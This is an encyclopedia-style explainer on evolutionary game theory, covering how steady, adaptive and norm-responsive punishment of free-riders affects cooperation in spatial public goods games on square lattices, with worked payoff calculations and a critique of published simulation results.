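# Punishment triggered by local levels of cooperation or defection in structured populations

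## The spatial public goods game and the cost of punishing

Adaptive punishment is a family of rules in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population when successful ones gain imitators. Under these rules, players who fine free-riders start, strengthen, weaken or stop fining depending on how fast free-riding spreads or how many players nearby cooperate, free-ride or punish. Most of the research consists of computer simulations in which thousands or millions of simple players sit on a grid and copy one another. Fines can protect shared resources such as fisheries, clean air and welfare systems, but imposing them uses up some of the punisher's own resources, so punishers do worse than those who leave the job to others.

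### The game

The standard model is the public goods game. Five players decide at the same moment whether to put one unit each into a common pool. The pool then grows by a synergy factor r, a number greater than 1, and all five take an equal share, including anyone who put in nothing. Contributors are cooperators and the rest are defectors. If n of a player's four partners contribute, the player earns

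- r(n + 1)/5 − 1 as a cooperator,
- rn/5 as a defector.

In a group of five, a player earns 1 − r/5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partners do, because each unit contributed returns only r/5 to the contributor. With r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit and loses 0.4. Five cooperators then earn 2 each. If one of them stops contributing, that player's income rises to 2.4 and everyone else's falls to 1.4. If all five stop for the same reason, they all earn nothing. Defecting earns the individual more as long as r is below 5, the size of the group.

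In a well-mixed population, where groups form at random from the whole population, this arithmetic determines whether people cooperate. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, puts the boundary exactly at the group size. With groups of five, everybody ends up defecting when r is below 5 and cooperating when it is above 5.

### The lattice and the imitation rule

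People interact mostly with a limited circle, and structured populations model this. The players usually occupy an L × L square lattice, one per site, with opposite edges joined so that no site is on a boundary. A player and the four neighbours above, below, left and right form one group. Each neighbour is also the centre of a group, so every player belongs to five overlapping groups, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the five incomes. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, pointed out that the overlap links players who are not neighbours. A player's income depends on twelve other people, only four of whom the player can copy. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a study of artificial learners, still uses the same lattice, groups and payoffs.

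Strategies spread by imitation. The simulation picks a random player x and a random neighbour y, and works out their total incomes, Px and Py. Player y then takes over x's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(Py − Px)/K]).

The parameter K is the noise, or uncertainty, in the decision. At K = 0.5, the value in most of the papers discussed here, a player copies a neighbour who earns one unit more with probability 0.88, and a neighbour who earns one unit less with probability 0.12. As K approaches zero, players copy only neighbours who earn more. As K becomes very large, the probability of copying approaches one half regardless of earnings. One Monte Carlo step consists of L² such decisions, so each player gets one chance to change strategy on average. Simulations can need up to ten million steps before the mix of strategies settles.

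Players' payoffs depend on how cooperators and defectors are arranged. At a straight border between a region of cooperators and a region of defectors, each cooperator belongs to five groups that contain 18 contributions in total, and earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector directly across belongs to five groups with 7 contributions in total, and earns 7r/5. The cooperator therefore earns more when r exceeds about 2.3, less than half the value needed in a well-mixed population. This protection by clustering is called spatial reciprocity, or network reciprocity. Martin Nowak and Robert May described it in 1992 for the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player relative of this game.

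The protection depends on the shape of the border, however. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4r, while each cooperator next to it earns 4.6r − 5, so the defector earns more when r is below 8.3. Straight borders favour cooperators, but noisy imitation keeps making the borders ragged, which favours defectors, so the real threshold lies well above 2.3.

In simulations with K = 0.5, cooperators die out below r = 3.74 and eliminate defectors above r = 5.49. Between these values the two coexist, and the share of cooperators rises continuously from zero to one. The field measures the effect of any form of punishment against these two thresholds. When r is between 5 and 5.49, a well-mixed population would cooperate fully, but on the lattice a few defectors survive, scattered among cooperators who earn less than they do.

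Both numbers hold only for K = 0.5. Szolnoki and colleagues varied K and r together and found that, in groups of five, the r that cooperators need to survive falls steadily as the noise K falls. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) use K = 0.1 in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, so their thresholds cannot be compared directly with those of the older papers.

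### Steady punishment and the second-order free-rider

Now add a third strategy, the punisher, who contributes like any cooperator and also pays to fine every defector in the group. Fine and cost never change, hence the name steady punishment. Let n again count the contributors among a player's four partners, punishing or not, while p counts the punishers and d the defectors. In one group the payoffs are

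- r(n + 1)/5 − 1 for a pure cooperator, who never punishes,
- r(n + 1)/5 − 1 − γd/4 for a punisher,
- rn/5 − βp/4 for a defector.

Because of the division by four, β is the most a defector can lose to punishment in one group, when all the other players are punishers, and γ is the most a punisher can lose by punishing, when all the others defect. Some papers don't divide by four. Lee and colleagues, for example, charge the full amount for each act of punishment, so a fine of 0.5 in their notation equals β = 2 here.

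A defector's fine depends on the number of punishers in its group. At r = 3.8, a defector saves 0.24 per group by not contributing. With β = 0.3, four punishers fine it a total of 0.3, which is more than it saves. Three punishers fine it only 0.225, so defecting still gives a higher payoff than contributing.

A punisher never earns more than a pure cooperator in the same position, and earns less whenever the group contains a defector. Pure cooperators are second-order free-riders because they contribute to the pool and benefit from the fines without bearing the cost of punishing. In a well-mixed population, pure cooperators therefore displace punishers, the fines stop, and defectors then displace the pure cooperators. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, describe the pure cooperators as crowding out the allies they need to survive. *Evolutionary dynamics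 in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) still addresses this problem. It models punishers with a fine β and a smaller cost γ in a finite population, and tries to ease the second-order problem by letting the multiplier vary with the make-up of the group.

### What steady punishers achieve on a lattice

Dirk Helbing, Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and György Szabó found in 2010 that a lattice can reverse this result without additional mechanisms such as reputation or the right to opt out. Their first paper, *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, started each simulation with equal numbers of pure cooperators, defectors, punishers, and defectors who punish other defectors. It tested a range of fines and costs at synergy factors of r = 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4. Defectors eliminated everyone else when both r and the ratio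 of fine to cost were low. With a large enough fine, punishers eliminated both defectors and pure cooperators. Punishers needed a smaller fine-to-cost ratio when r was higher.

In one run at r = 4.4 with β = γ = 0.1, defectors were in the majority after 10 steps. By step 100 pure cooperators had overtaken them, and by step 500 pure cooperators and punishers had separated into different clusters with defectors in between. At step 2,000 the pure cooperators were gone, and a few defectors survived among a large majority of punishers. Once separated, the two kinds of cooperator no longer compete directly, and punishers do better against the defectors who surround both.

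If the fine is so high that defectors vanish early, pure cooperators and punishers earn the same, because there is nobody left to fine, and copying between them becomes random. Physicists call this process the voter model. Clusters merge extremely slowly, and some runs took ten million steps on a 400 × 400 lattice. Helbing and colleagues report that punishers win this phase too, since they are in the majority by the time defectors disappear. But in a voter model a strategy's chance of taking over a finite population equals its share at the start, so the majority is likely but not certain to win. Rare mutations that keep producing a few defectors help punishers take over much faster, because each new defector restores the conditions in which punishers do better.

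The results also held for groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25 players, and on randomly rewired networks in which every player kept four neighbours. Defectors who punished mattered only in a small region of the parameter space where punishing cost almost nothing.

*Punish, but not too hard* reduced the contest to three strategies at a time, and its results make a good first lesson in reading a phase diagram. Such a diagram is a map with, usually, the fine on one axis and the cost on the other. Every point stands for a simulation run until the mix of strategies stops changing, and each region carries the names of the strategies still alive at the end. For pure cooperators, defectors and punishers at r = 3.8, there are three regions:

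| Region | Where it lies | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| C+D | small fines | pure cooperators and defectors, as if nobody punished |
| D+P | intermediate fines, only if γ is below about 0.65 | defectors and punishers |
| P | large fines, at any cost | punishers alone |

As the fine β rises at a fixed cost of γ = 0.1, punishers at first die out and the fine has no effect. At a threshold value of the fine, punishers abruptly replace pure cooperators in a discontinuous, or first-order, transition. Beyond it, the share of defectors shrinks gradually and reaches zero at β ≈ 0.326, in a continuous, or second-order, transition. Just before this point, the share of defectors falls as the distance to the critical fine raised to the power 0.584, the exponent found in directed percolation, a standard model of spreading processes that die out. Near a continuous transition, a slightly higher fine slightly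 reduces the share of defectors, whereas near a discontinuous one it either has no effect or changes the regime completely. Diagrams usually draw one type of transition as a solid line and the other as a dashed line. At synergy factors low enough for cooperators to need punishment, low fines leave only defectors. At still lower synergy factors, the region where defectors and punishers coexist (D+P) disappears, so raising the fine switches the whole lattice from defectors to punishers.

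In the other half of the paper, which gives it its title, the only players who punish are defectors. At r = 3.8 and a cost below about 0.095, a moderate fine lets them form an alliance with pure cooperators that drives out ordinary defectors. But punishing defectors also fine one another, so large fines reduce their numbers until the alliance fails. At γ = 0.01, punishing defectors die out at a fine of about 3.9, and above that the lattice looks the same as it would without punishment.

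### Cyclic dominance

Three strategies can also coexist through cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors. Punishers take territory from defectors, defectors take it from pure cooperators, and pure cooperators take it from punishers. None of the three can die out, because the strategy each one invades keeps being replenished, and moving fronts between the strategies fill the lattice. This works against punishment because defectors can always survive by invading pure cooperators.

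Published results conflict on whether steady punishment produces such a cycle. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review, credits the result to the first of the 2010 papers, but the phase diagrams in that paper never show more than two surviving strategies. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, ruled out a three-strategy cycle for punishers who pay per defector, arguing that such punishers and pure cooperators earn the same when they are among themselves. Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, found the full cycle with steady punishers at r = 1.7, β = 5 and γ = 2.5.

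The payoffs favour the later finding. The argument from equal earnings holds only where no defector is in reach, whereas the cycle depends on what happens at the borders. At the same straight border, with the 2012 values, a pure cooperator earns 1.1 against the defector's 2.4 and loses ground. A punisher earns −3.3, but the fines push the opposing defector down to −6.4, so the punisher gains ground. Where pure cooperators and punishers stand side by side facing defectors, the pure cooperators avoid the cost of punishing and earn more. The earlier papers may have missed the cycle because they did not cover so low an r, or because their lattices were too small. The simulations behind the first 2010 diagrams used sides of 200 to 1,200, whereas the 2012 cycle needs a lattice of 7,000 × 7,000 when started at random.

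### Why small lattices give wrong survivors

Under pure imitation, a strategy that dies out can never return because no player is left to copy it from. On a small lattice, chance alone can eliminate a strategy that would have survived on a larger one. The simulation then settles into a state that looks stable but has the wrong surviving strategies.

Szolnoki and colleagues showed that a small lattice can give a misleading result for pool punishment, in which punishers pay a fixed amount into a fund whether or not there is anyone to fine. At r = 2.0, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.79, a 390 × 390 lattice with randomly scattered strategies contained only punishers within 1,000 steps. When the strategies instead started in large blocks, the same lattice settled into a three-strategy cycle. The cycle displaced the punishers when the two end states met on one lattice, so it was the true outcome. Random starts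 reach it reliably only when the lattice's side exceeds 1,500.

A cyclic pattern needs space and time to form, but when strategies are scattered at random, defectors start out surrounded by cooperators and multiply quickly. If one of the strategies in the cycle dies out during this early growth, the pattern can never form. On a very large lattice, it forms somewhere by chance and then spreads.

When three or more strategies compete, Perc and colleagues recommend dividing the lattice into large blocks, letting a different candidate mixture settle in each, and only then allowing copying across the borders to see which mixture advances. Even on a 1,200 × 1,200 lattice, Lee and colleagues found that patchy and random starts led to measurably different final mixtures after 100,000 steps. They chose random starts with very rare mutations, which can reintroduce a lost strategy. A phase diagram from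 small lattices, with no mutation and no block test of this kind, deserves some suspicion, especially where it shows only one strategy surviving.

### Two ways to waste a fine

Even a correct phase diagram shows only which strategies survive, not how much the punishers spent. Steady punishers may spend a lot and achieve little. Lee and colleagues identify this burden on punishers as the source of the second-order problem. Perc and Szolnoki found a particularly bad case in a steady punisher model at r = 4.5, where cooperators can survive without fines. With β = 1.8 and γ = 3.6, the punishers died out quickly, leaving pure cooperators and defectors to share the lattice as they would have without punishment.

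Perc and Szolnoki trace the waste to two situations in which real punishers would probably hold back. In one, fining achieves nothing. With r = 3.8, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, a lone punisher among four defectors loses 0.2 in that group, while each defector loses 0.075, less than the 0.24 it saves by defecting. The defectors go on defecting, and the punisher's lower payoff makes it more likely to copy one of them.

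The other waste is fining that is no longer needed. Punishers who pay per defector spend nothing once the defectors have gone, so this waste occurs while defectors are still present but have stopped advancing, for instance along a smooth border where clustering already keeps cooperators ahead. A punisher whose fines stay constant keeps paying there for every defector in reach, every round, and earns less than the neighbouring pure cooperators. Perc and Szolnoki's remedy was to raise fines only after defectors had taken a cooperator's place, and to let them fade when the advance stopped.

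## Punishment triggered by the spread of defectors

In Perc and Szolnoki's lattice model, any cooperator can become a punisher for a while and then stop, so punishers are not a separate strategy. The simulation starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors in random positions. Perc and Szolnoki wanted to avoid wasted fines and to reflect that people who feel threatened by a rise in antisocial behaviour tend to sanction more often and more severely, as governments do when they tighten security after a terrorist attack.

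### The rule step by step

Every player carries a whole number π, its punishing activity, which sets how heavily it fines. The number changes as follows:

1. At the start π is 0 for everyone, so nobody fines anybody.
2. Whenever a defector converts a cooperator, all the remaining cooperators in all the groups of the converted player raise their π by 1.
3. If defectors fail to spread, every cooperator whose π is above 0 lowers it by 1 at every second round.
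4. A player who switches strategy, in either direction, starts again at π = 0.
5. A cooperator who compares incomes with another cooperator may copy that neighbour's π, with the same probability formula that governs the copying of strategies.

A round is one Monte Carlo step. The converted player's five groups contain twelve other players: its four neighbours, the four players diagonally next to it, and the four players two sites away in a straight line. At least one of the twelve is the defector who converted it, so at most eleven cooperators respond. A player can therefore react to a conversion up to two sites away. Once active, it fines every defector in its own groups, including those uninvolved in the conversion.

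Because players copy activity from each other, the second-order free-rider problem remains. If two neighbouring cooperators face the same defectors, one with π = 1 and the other with π = 0, the idle one earns more, so the punisher will probably copy it and stop fining. Activity can therefore disappear faster than it would through decay alone.

Some details of the rule are ambiguous. In the paper's introduction, activity falls after each full round, but in the model section it falls every second round. It is also unclear whether "fail to spread" refers to a player's own surroundings or to the whole lattice. Perc and Szolnoki describe activity as drifting to zero wherever no conversions occur nearby, which suggests the local reading. Anyone repeating the simulations has to choose an interpretation, and the choice affects how long each punisher bears the cost of punishing.

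### A trigger that ignores how many defectors there are

A cooperator's punishing activity rises only when a nearby player switches to defection. A cooperator surrounded by four defectors fines none of them if no player within two sites has recently switched. A cooperator whose groups contained no defectors can start fining as soon as a player two sites away switches.

*Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012), a study of well-mixed populations, describes its model as one in which the severity of punishment depends on the number of defectors. Under such a rule, a cooperator surrounded by defectors would in every round lose the most payoff by punishing, whether or not the defectors were spreading.

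The trigger also responds only to losses. If cooperators along a stretch of border gain ten players and lose one, all the cooperators near the lost player still raise their activity. Where cooperators and defectors coexist in the long run, players keep switching in both directions, so some cooperators are always responding to a loss.

### Payoffs

Two parameters determine what activity is worth. The step Δ is the amount by which the fine grows with each unit of activity, and the cost ratio α is what a punisher pays for each unit of fine. With n contributors and d defectors among a player's four partners, the payoffs in one group are

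- r(n + 1)/5 − 1 − απΔd/4 for a cooperator with activity π,
- rn/5 − ΔS/4 for a defector, where S is the sum of the activities of all cooperators in the group.

At any given moment, a cooperator with activity π acts as a steady punisher with β = πΔ and γ = απΔ. Fining lowers the punisher's payoff less than the defector's when α is below 1, and more when α is above 1.

With r = 1.7, Δ = 5 and α = 0.5, a defector saves 1 − 1.7/5 = 0.66 in each group by not contributing. A single cooperator with π = 1 takes 5/4 = 1.25 from the defector, nearly twice the saving, and pays 0.625 itself. With π = 2, both amounts double. The rule does not cap π or limit players to a budget, so a punisher can spend more on punishment than it earns from the pool.

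The effect of a single conversion is easiest to see on a straight border between cooperators and defectors, with the same parameters. Suppose a defector converts one cooperator in the front row. The eight cooperators close enough to respond all go from π = 0 to π = 1. The table gives total incomes over five groups for the players around the converted site.

| Player | Income if nobody fines | Income once the eight respond |
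|---|---|---|
| The newly converted defector | 4.4 | −11.8 |
| The cooperator directly behind it | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Each cooperator beside it in the front row | 0.4 | −5.2 |
| The defector facing that front-row cooperator | 1.7 | −4.6 |

Without fines, the new defector earns more than all of its cooperating neighbours, and at the usual noise level it would convert the cooperator behind it with probability 0.98 at their first comparison. Fines reduce its earnings far below those of any cooperating neighbour, so it is almost certain to switch back the first time it compares itself with one of them, and three of its four neighbours are cooperators.

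The cooperators on either side of the gap are the most vulnerable, since each loses payoff in nine encounters with defectors. They still earn about 0.6 less than the defectors in front of them. If more losses nearby raised all eight to π = 2, the two sides would earn the same in this arrangement, and at π = 3 the cooperators would earn 0.6 more. With a response of fixed size, the defectors would keep their advantage however long the losses continued.

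### How much cooperation the rule achieves

Perc and Szolnoki drew a phase diagram for each of four cost ratios, with the synergy factor r on the horizontal axis and the step Δ on the vertical axis. Raising Δ raises the fine and the cost together, whereas the two vary independently in the diagrams for steady punishment. The regions show only whether cooperators and defectors survive, not how many of the cooperators are punishing.

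| Cost ratio α | Largest Δ simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | Small steps are enough for coexistence or full cooperation at low r; all transitions are continuous |
| 0.5 | 7 | Full cooperation is possible at every r; below r = 2.7 it replaces full defection in one jump |
| 1 | 20 | No cooperation below r = 2.48, however large Δ is |
| 2 | 20 | Cooperators survive from r = 3.74 and can eliminate defectors only from r = 3.99 |

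Without punishment, cooperators survive above r = 3.74 and take over the whole population above r = 5.49. At α = 1, the rule lowers the survival threshold by more than 1. At α = 2, the survival threshold stays at 3.74, but the threshold for full cooperation falls from 5.49 to 3.99. Punishment at this higher cost thus cannot save cooperators who would otherwise die out, but it can help those who already survive to eliminate the remaining defectors.

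Full cooperation at r = 1, which needs Δ above 6.5 when α = 0.5, is the most striking result but also the least useful. The pool returns exactly what the players put in, so a lattice of cooperators earns zero, the same as a lattice of defectors. Strong enough fines can enforce contributions whether or not they produce anything, and a diagram of surviving strategies does not distinguish the two cases.

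Some simple arithmetic accounts for the turning point at α = 1. At a straight border, each front-row cooperator meets defectors seven times over its five groups, and each front-row defector meets cooperators seven times. If all the cooperators have the same activity π, a front-row cooperator's lead over the defector opposite is

11r/5 − 5 + 7(1 − α)πΔ/4.

The first two terms are the advantage from clustering, which is positive above r = 2.27. The last term is the net effect of punishment. It is positive when α is below 1, so a large enough Δ can make up for any shortfall in r. At r = 1 and α = 0.5 the shortfall is 2.8, and Δ = 3.2 would cover it if every cooperator near the border always had π = 1. In the simulations, Δ had to be about twice that, which is consistent with punishers' activity repeatedly lapsing.

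When α is 1, the last term vanishes because fines and costs cancel. Cooperators then have to rely on clustering, which fits the simulated limit of r = 2.48, only a little above 2.27. When α is 2, the last term is negative, so a border of equally active punishers does worse than one where nobody punishes. The rule still helps cooperators at both values of α. The explanation must involve borders that are not straight or cooperators who are not equally active, and in the first comparison with steady punishment it involves both.

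### Keeping the border straight

Perc and Szolnoki ran the adaptive and steady models from the same starting patterns and recorded snapshots of the lattice during the simulations. In these runs, steady punishers behave like cooperators whose π is fixed at 1, so they impose a fine of β = Δ at a cost of γ = αΔ.

The first comparison used r = 2.8, α = 1 and Δ = 7.4, and started with a ragged border between cooperators and defectors. The lattice had only 62 × 62 sites so that different levels of activity would be visible in the pictures. At this r, all cooperators would die out without punishment. In the run with steady punishment, every cooperator was a punisher from the start. The border became more ragged, defectors pushed through it within about 20 rounds, and the run ended in full defection. This happened even though leaving out pure cooperators should have helped the punishers, since no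 one could free-ride on their punishment.

In the adaptive run, a few very active punishers appeared where defectors had broken through. The border became straight again, defectors could no longer advance, and punishment fell, then stopped once the defectors had died out. Perc and Szolnoki call these temporary punishers gatekeepers. They are rare, stay at the borders, and fine heavily there, while cooperators in the interior of a cluster have π = 0 because no conversions happen near them.

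Straightening a ragged border helps cooperators so much because it removes the many corners from which defectors can advance along the row. At r = 2.8, a front-row cooperator on a straight border earns 1.2 more than the defector opposite. If the border shifts sideways by one site, it forms a corner. The cooperator there meets defectors ten times instead of seven, and its payoff minus that of the neighbouring defector at the corner is r − 5, or −2.2. Corners therefore favour defectors whenever r is below 5.

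Steady punishment at α = 1 changes neither of these numbers. Over ten encounters, the corner cooperator loses as much by punishing as the corner defector loses in fines, so the defector keeps its lead of 2.2 however large the fine is.

The adaptive rule can break this tie because activity differs from player to player. Under the fourth instruction, a defector who switches back to cooperation starts at π = 0, while the cooperators around it are still active. If such a newcomer stands at a corner and its fellow cooperators have π = 1, it pays nothing for punishment, and the defector next to it loses 8 × 7.4/4 = 14.8, far more than the cooperator's shortfall of 2.2. Resetting activity thus lets the recovered front row regain its income while the players behind and beside it do the fining.

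Simulations of a related model, reviewed by Perc and colleagues, support this explanation. Cooperators in this model have no trigger and punish in each group with a fixed probability. At r = 4 and a fine of 2, defectors took over most of the lattice both when cooperators never punished and when they always did. When cooperators punished half of the time, they eliminated the defectors. Most of the ground gained from defectors went to cooperators who were not punishing at that moment, but these cooperators gained ground only where punishers were present. Limited second-order free-riding, by different players at different times, keeps punishment costs from becoming too high for cooperators at the front to survive.

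The fines compared at r = 2.8 are unequal, however, because steady punishers always fine 7.4, while adaptive punishers who have seen two conversions fine 14.8. The adaptive rule therefore differs from the steady one in three ways: punishers can fine more heavily, they fine only near where defectors have spread, and neighbouring cooperators can have different activities. Perc and Szolnoki did not test these differences separately, which they could have done, for example, by doubling the steady punishers' fine or by giving all cooperators near a conversion the same activity.

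### Preventing the rock-paper-scissors cycle

The second comparison used r = 1.7, α = 0.5 and Δ = 5, the values at which steady punishment leads to the three-way cycle. The 240 × 240 lattice started in layers, one for each strategy, so that the cycle could form at this small size. In the steady run, the cycle formed, and defectors, punishers and pure cooperators replaced one another in turn over 1,800 rounds. The adaptive run started with layers of cooperators and defectors, and cooperators won.

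The cycle depends on a territory of pure cooperators whom defectors can invade without penalty. Under the adaptive rule, no such territory lasts. A cluster of idle cooperators looks like a cluster of pure ones until defectors replace one of its members, and then all the cooperators nearby start fining. However, idle cooperators still do better than active ones and replace them.

Perc and Szolnoki add that smooth borders protect the cooperators who do not punish, by maximizing the benefits of clustering. That cannot be the full explanation at r = 1.7, because even on a perfectly straight border, an idle front-row cooperator earns less than the defector opposite. At K = 0.5, the defectors would convert nearly a quarter of an idle front row in every round. The border holds because those conversions trigger new fines almost immediately. When everyone near the border is at π = 1, the same cooperator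 earns about 3 more than the defector opposite, and conversions nearly stop until punishment activity decays and the process starts again. At low r, cooperators at the border are therefore punishing much of the time.

### Winning where cooperation is already easy

The third comparison uses r = 4.5, α = 2 and Δ = 1.8, where steady punishers die out and pure cooperators and defectors coexist. The adaptive run, on 240 × 240 sites, also began badly for cooperators, with defectors spreading so quickly that they seemed set to win. Then one sufficiently large cluster of cooperators formed, with active punishers along its edge, and expanded. Defectors were dying out by round 2,000, and the run ended in full cooperation.

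Perc and Szolnoki conclude that societies with a productive common pool need not tolerate any remaining free-riders if their members can punish temporarily. They attribute this to the small losses that adaptive punishers bear, but the losses are not small for everyone. When a defector converts one cooperator on a straight border at these values, the income of the cooperators beside the gap falls from 9.4 to 1.3 once they start fining, while the new defector's falls from 11.7 to 5.9. The fines make these two cooperators more likely to defect next. Only the cooperator directly behind the gap improves its position, since its lead over the new defector doubles from about 3 to about 6.

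A single gap therefore does not explain why the cluster grows, and the snapshots do not show which encounters favoured the cooperators. The review of the probabilistic model gives the share of conversions between each pair of strategies. Similar counts for the adaptive model would show whether idle cooperators make most of the gains there too.

The three snapshot comparisons are single runs at hand-picked parameter values. The phase diagrams come from far more simulation, with lattices of up to 7,000 × 7,000 sites and up to ten million rounds near the transitions. All the simulations use a square lattice, groups of five and K = 0.5. Helbing and colleagues had tested steady punishment with larger groups and on rewired networks, but the 2012 paper does not test the adaptive rule in those settings. The adaptive rule may depend more on the regular lattice than steady punishment does, because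 it works by straightening borders, and a randomly rewired network has no straight borders.

### Is the spending really negligible?

Perc and Szolnoki claim in the abstract that cooperation can be achieved with "globally negligible investments", and they repeat the claim in the summary. No graph in the paper plots the investment in punishment across the population. They infer that it is negligible from two observations: active punishers exist only along borders, and their activity fades once defectors stop advancing. Perc and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2017 review without adding a measurement.

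The inference holds for the final state when cooperators win, because no defectors or conversions remain and spending on punishment is zero. But steady punishers also spend nothing once they have eliminated all defectors. The adaptive rule can therefore reduce spending only before defectors disappear, or in states where they survive.

During the transition, punishment is expensive wherever it occurs. In the example at r = 1.7, the eight cooperators who respond to one conversion pay a total of 27.5 per round, and the defectors around them lose 55. Since a cooperator in the interior of a cluster earns 3.5 per round, punishing one conversion for one round destroys about as much as 24 interior cooperators earn. The total for the lattice depends on how many conversions are being punished at the same time, which varies greatly with r.

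At r = 2.8, a cooperator on a straight border earns more than the defector opposite, and when the two are compared, the cooperator becomes a defector with a probability of only 0.09. A front-row player would then see a conversion in its own row about once in eleven rounds, and would punish for perhaps one or two rounds each time. With large clusters, few players would be punishing at any moment, and "negligible" seems a fair description. At r = 1.7, the same estimate gives almost one conversion per round near each front-row player that is not already punishing, so most of the border would be punishing much of the time. The average cost per player could still be small on a big lattice with few borders, but it would be much larger in the early rounds after a random start, when nearly everyone is close to a border.

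Where cooperators and defectors coexist permanently, the borders between them persist, and so does the cost of punishment. The claim is weakest in these cases, which occupy large regions of the phase diagrams. The simulations already compute each punisher's cost to determine incomes, so it would have been easy to plot the total cost over time for both triggered and steady punishers. A full account would also have to include the income destroyed by fines.

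Perc and Szolnoki note that their result agrees with work on well-mixed populations by Robert Boyd and colleagues, in which rare and coordinated punishment raised the average income of groups, but the models' rules differ too much for this agreement to count as confirmation. Lee and colleagues cite the 2012 model for the idea that linking punishment to local conditions saves resources. They also find that targeted punishment works best along borders, but they measure the smallest fine that defeats defectors, not the total that punishers spend.

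The rule still allows wasteful punishment. Activity falls when defectors stop spreading, so punishers stop paying for fines they no longer need. But where fining fails, defectors keep spreading, and each new loss raises the activity and costs of the remaining cooperators as their prospects worsen. At r = 1.7, a lone cooperator surrounded by defectors pays 12.5 per round if its activity is 1, and 25 if it is 2. Perc and Szolnoki had criticised earlier models for ignoring punishers' reluctance to pay for ineffective sanctions, but their own rule ignores it too. Instead, cooperators who keep paying for failed punishment are lost through imitation, because a player with so low an income will soon copy somebody else.

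### Cooperators who never respond

The rule also leaves out cooperators who never punish, and these players matter for the second-order problem. In the steady model, a pure cooperator passes on its refusal to punish. In the adaptive model, a cooperator can be idle, and its idleness can spread by imitation, but it becomes a punisher the next time a neighbour defects. Because every cooperator responds this way, and being willing to respond does not lower their payoff while there is no trouble, the rule's success against second-order free-riders is partly built in. A fairer test would add pure cooperators who ignore the trigger and let them compete with the responsive ones.

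Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding*, ran this test for rewards. The trigger is the same, but only rewarding cooperators respond to it. Each unit of activity gives every other cooperator in the group a bonus of Δ/4 and reduces the rewarder's payoff by αΔ/4 per recipient. Pure cooperators receive these bonuses but never give any. With steady rewards at r = 2 and α = 0.1, defectors survived at almost every Δ, since pure cooperators exploited the rewarders and defectors exploited the pure cooperators. With adaptive rewards, pure cooperators never became established, and rewarders took over the whole lattice once Δ was large enough. At r = 3.5 and r = 4.4, however, all three strategies could coexist when the cost of rewarding was moderate. Pure cooperators can thus survive in an adaptive model, at least when the incentive is a reward.

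The same study compared adaptive rewards with adaptive fines, this time without pure cooperators. At α = 0.4, punishers eliminated defectors with a much smaller Δ than rewarders needed. The likely reason is visible in snapshots at r = 2 and Δ = 2. Rewarders advanced faster into defector territory, and by round 300 some had reached the edge of the lattice, while the punishers had barely moved. But the rewarders left a ragged border where defectors could survive indefinitely. The punishers advanced slowly along a compact front and had removed all the defectors by the end.

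## Fines that double when cooperators are the majority, or the minority

In Perc and Szolnoki's model, punishers react to a nearby defection and keep fining for a while. Lee and colleagues use a rule that needs no memory: in every round, a punisher counts the contributors in its current group and, depending on the count, either fines at the normal rate or doubles both the fine and its own cost. They simulated two versions, one with double fines in groups where most players contribute and one with double fines in groups where most do not. Defectors died out at a smaller fine when punishers doubled fines in groups with mostly contributors. Lee and colleagues conclude that enforcement works best at the edge of compliant areas and is mostly wasted where hardly anybody complies.

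### Four strategies and two rules

The model uses the standard lattice, groups of five and imitation rule, with noise K = 0.1. Defectors, pure cooperators and steady punishers ("conventional" punishers in Lee and colleagues' terms) play as before. The fourth strategy, the responsive punisher ("norm-responsive" in the paper), also contributes and fines every defector, but at a rate that depends on the group.

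Under the majority rule (Model 1 in the paper), responsive punishers double the fine and the cost of punishing in groups where at least half of the members contribute. In a group of five, that means three or more contributors, including the punisher. Under the minority rule (Model 2), they double both in groups with only one or two contributors. Under either rule, they act like steady punishers in all other groups.

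Take a group with m contributors and d defectors, in which s of the contributors are steady punishers and q are responsive ones. Let k be 2 if the rule calls for doubling in this group and 1 if it does not. The payoffs are

- rm/5 − 1 for a pure cooperator,
- rm/5 − 1 − γd for a steady punisher,
- rm/5 − 1 − kγd for a responsive punisher,
- rm/5 − β(s + kq) for a defector.

Fines and costs here are in the units of Lee and colleagues, whose payoff formulas don't divide by four, so each value is a quarter of the equivalent β or γ used earlier.

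Players judge each of their five groups separately. A punisher in the front row of a straight border belongs to three groups with four contributors and one defector, one group of contributors only, and one group, centred on the defector opposite, in which it is the only contributor. It doubles its fines in the first three groups under the majority rule, but only in the last group under the minority rule. Under either rule, it therefore fines at two different rates in the same round.

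### When doubling helps a punisher

Doubling the fine lowers the payoffs of both defectors and punishers, so under imitation it helps punishers only if defectors lose more. Lee and colleagues ran most of their simulations at r = 2.5 and γ = 0.4, with fines around 0.5. When β = 0.5 and the only contributors are responsive punishers, the payoffs in two neighbouring kinds of group are as follows.

| Group | Fines | Punisher earns | Defector earns | Punisher's lead |
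|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 punishers, 2 defectors | normal | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 punishers, 2 defectors | doubled | −1.1 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 punishers, 3 defectors | normal | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 punishers, 3 defectors | doubled | −2.4 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

With three punishers, doubling turns a deficit of 0.3 into a lead of 0.4. With two, it widens the deficit from 1.2 to 1.4.

A general condition follows from the payoffs. It is a calculation, not a simulation result. If p punishers double in a group with d defectors, each punisher pays an extra γd and each defector loses an extra βp. Doubling improves the punishers' position relative to the defectors when βp is larger than γd. If the group contains nobody else, this is the same as saying that the punishers' share of the group must exceed

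γ/(β + γ).

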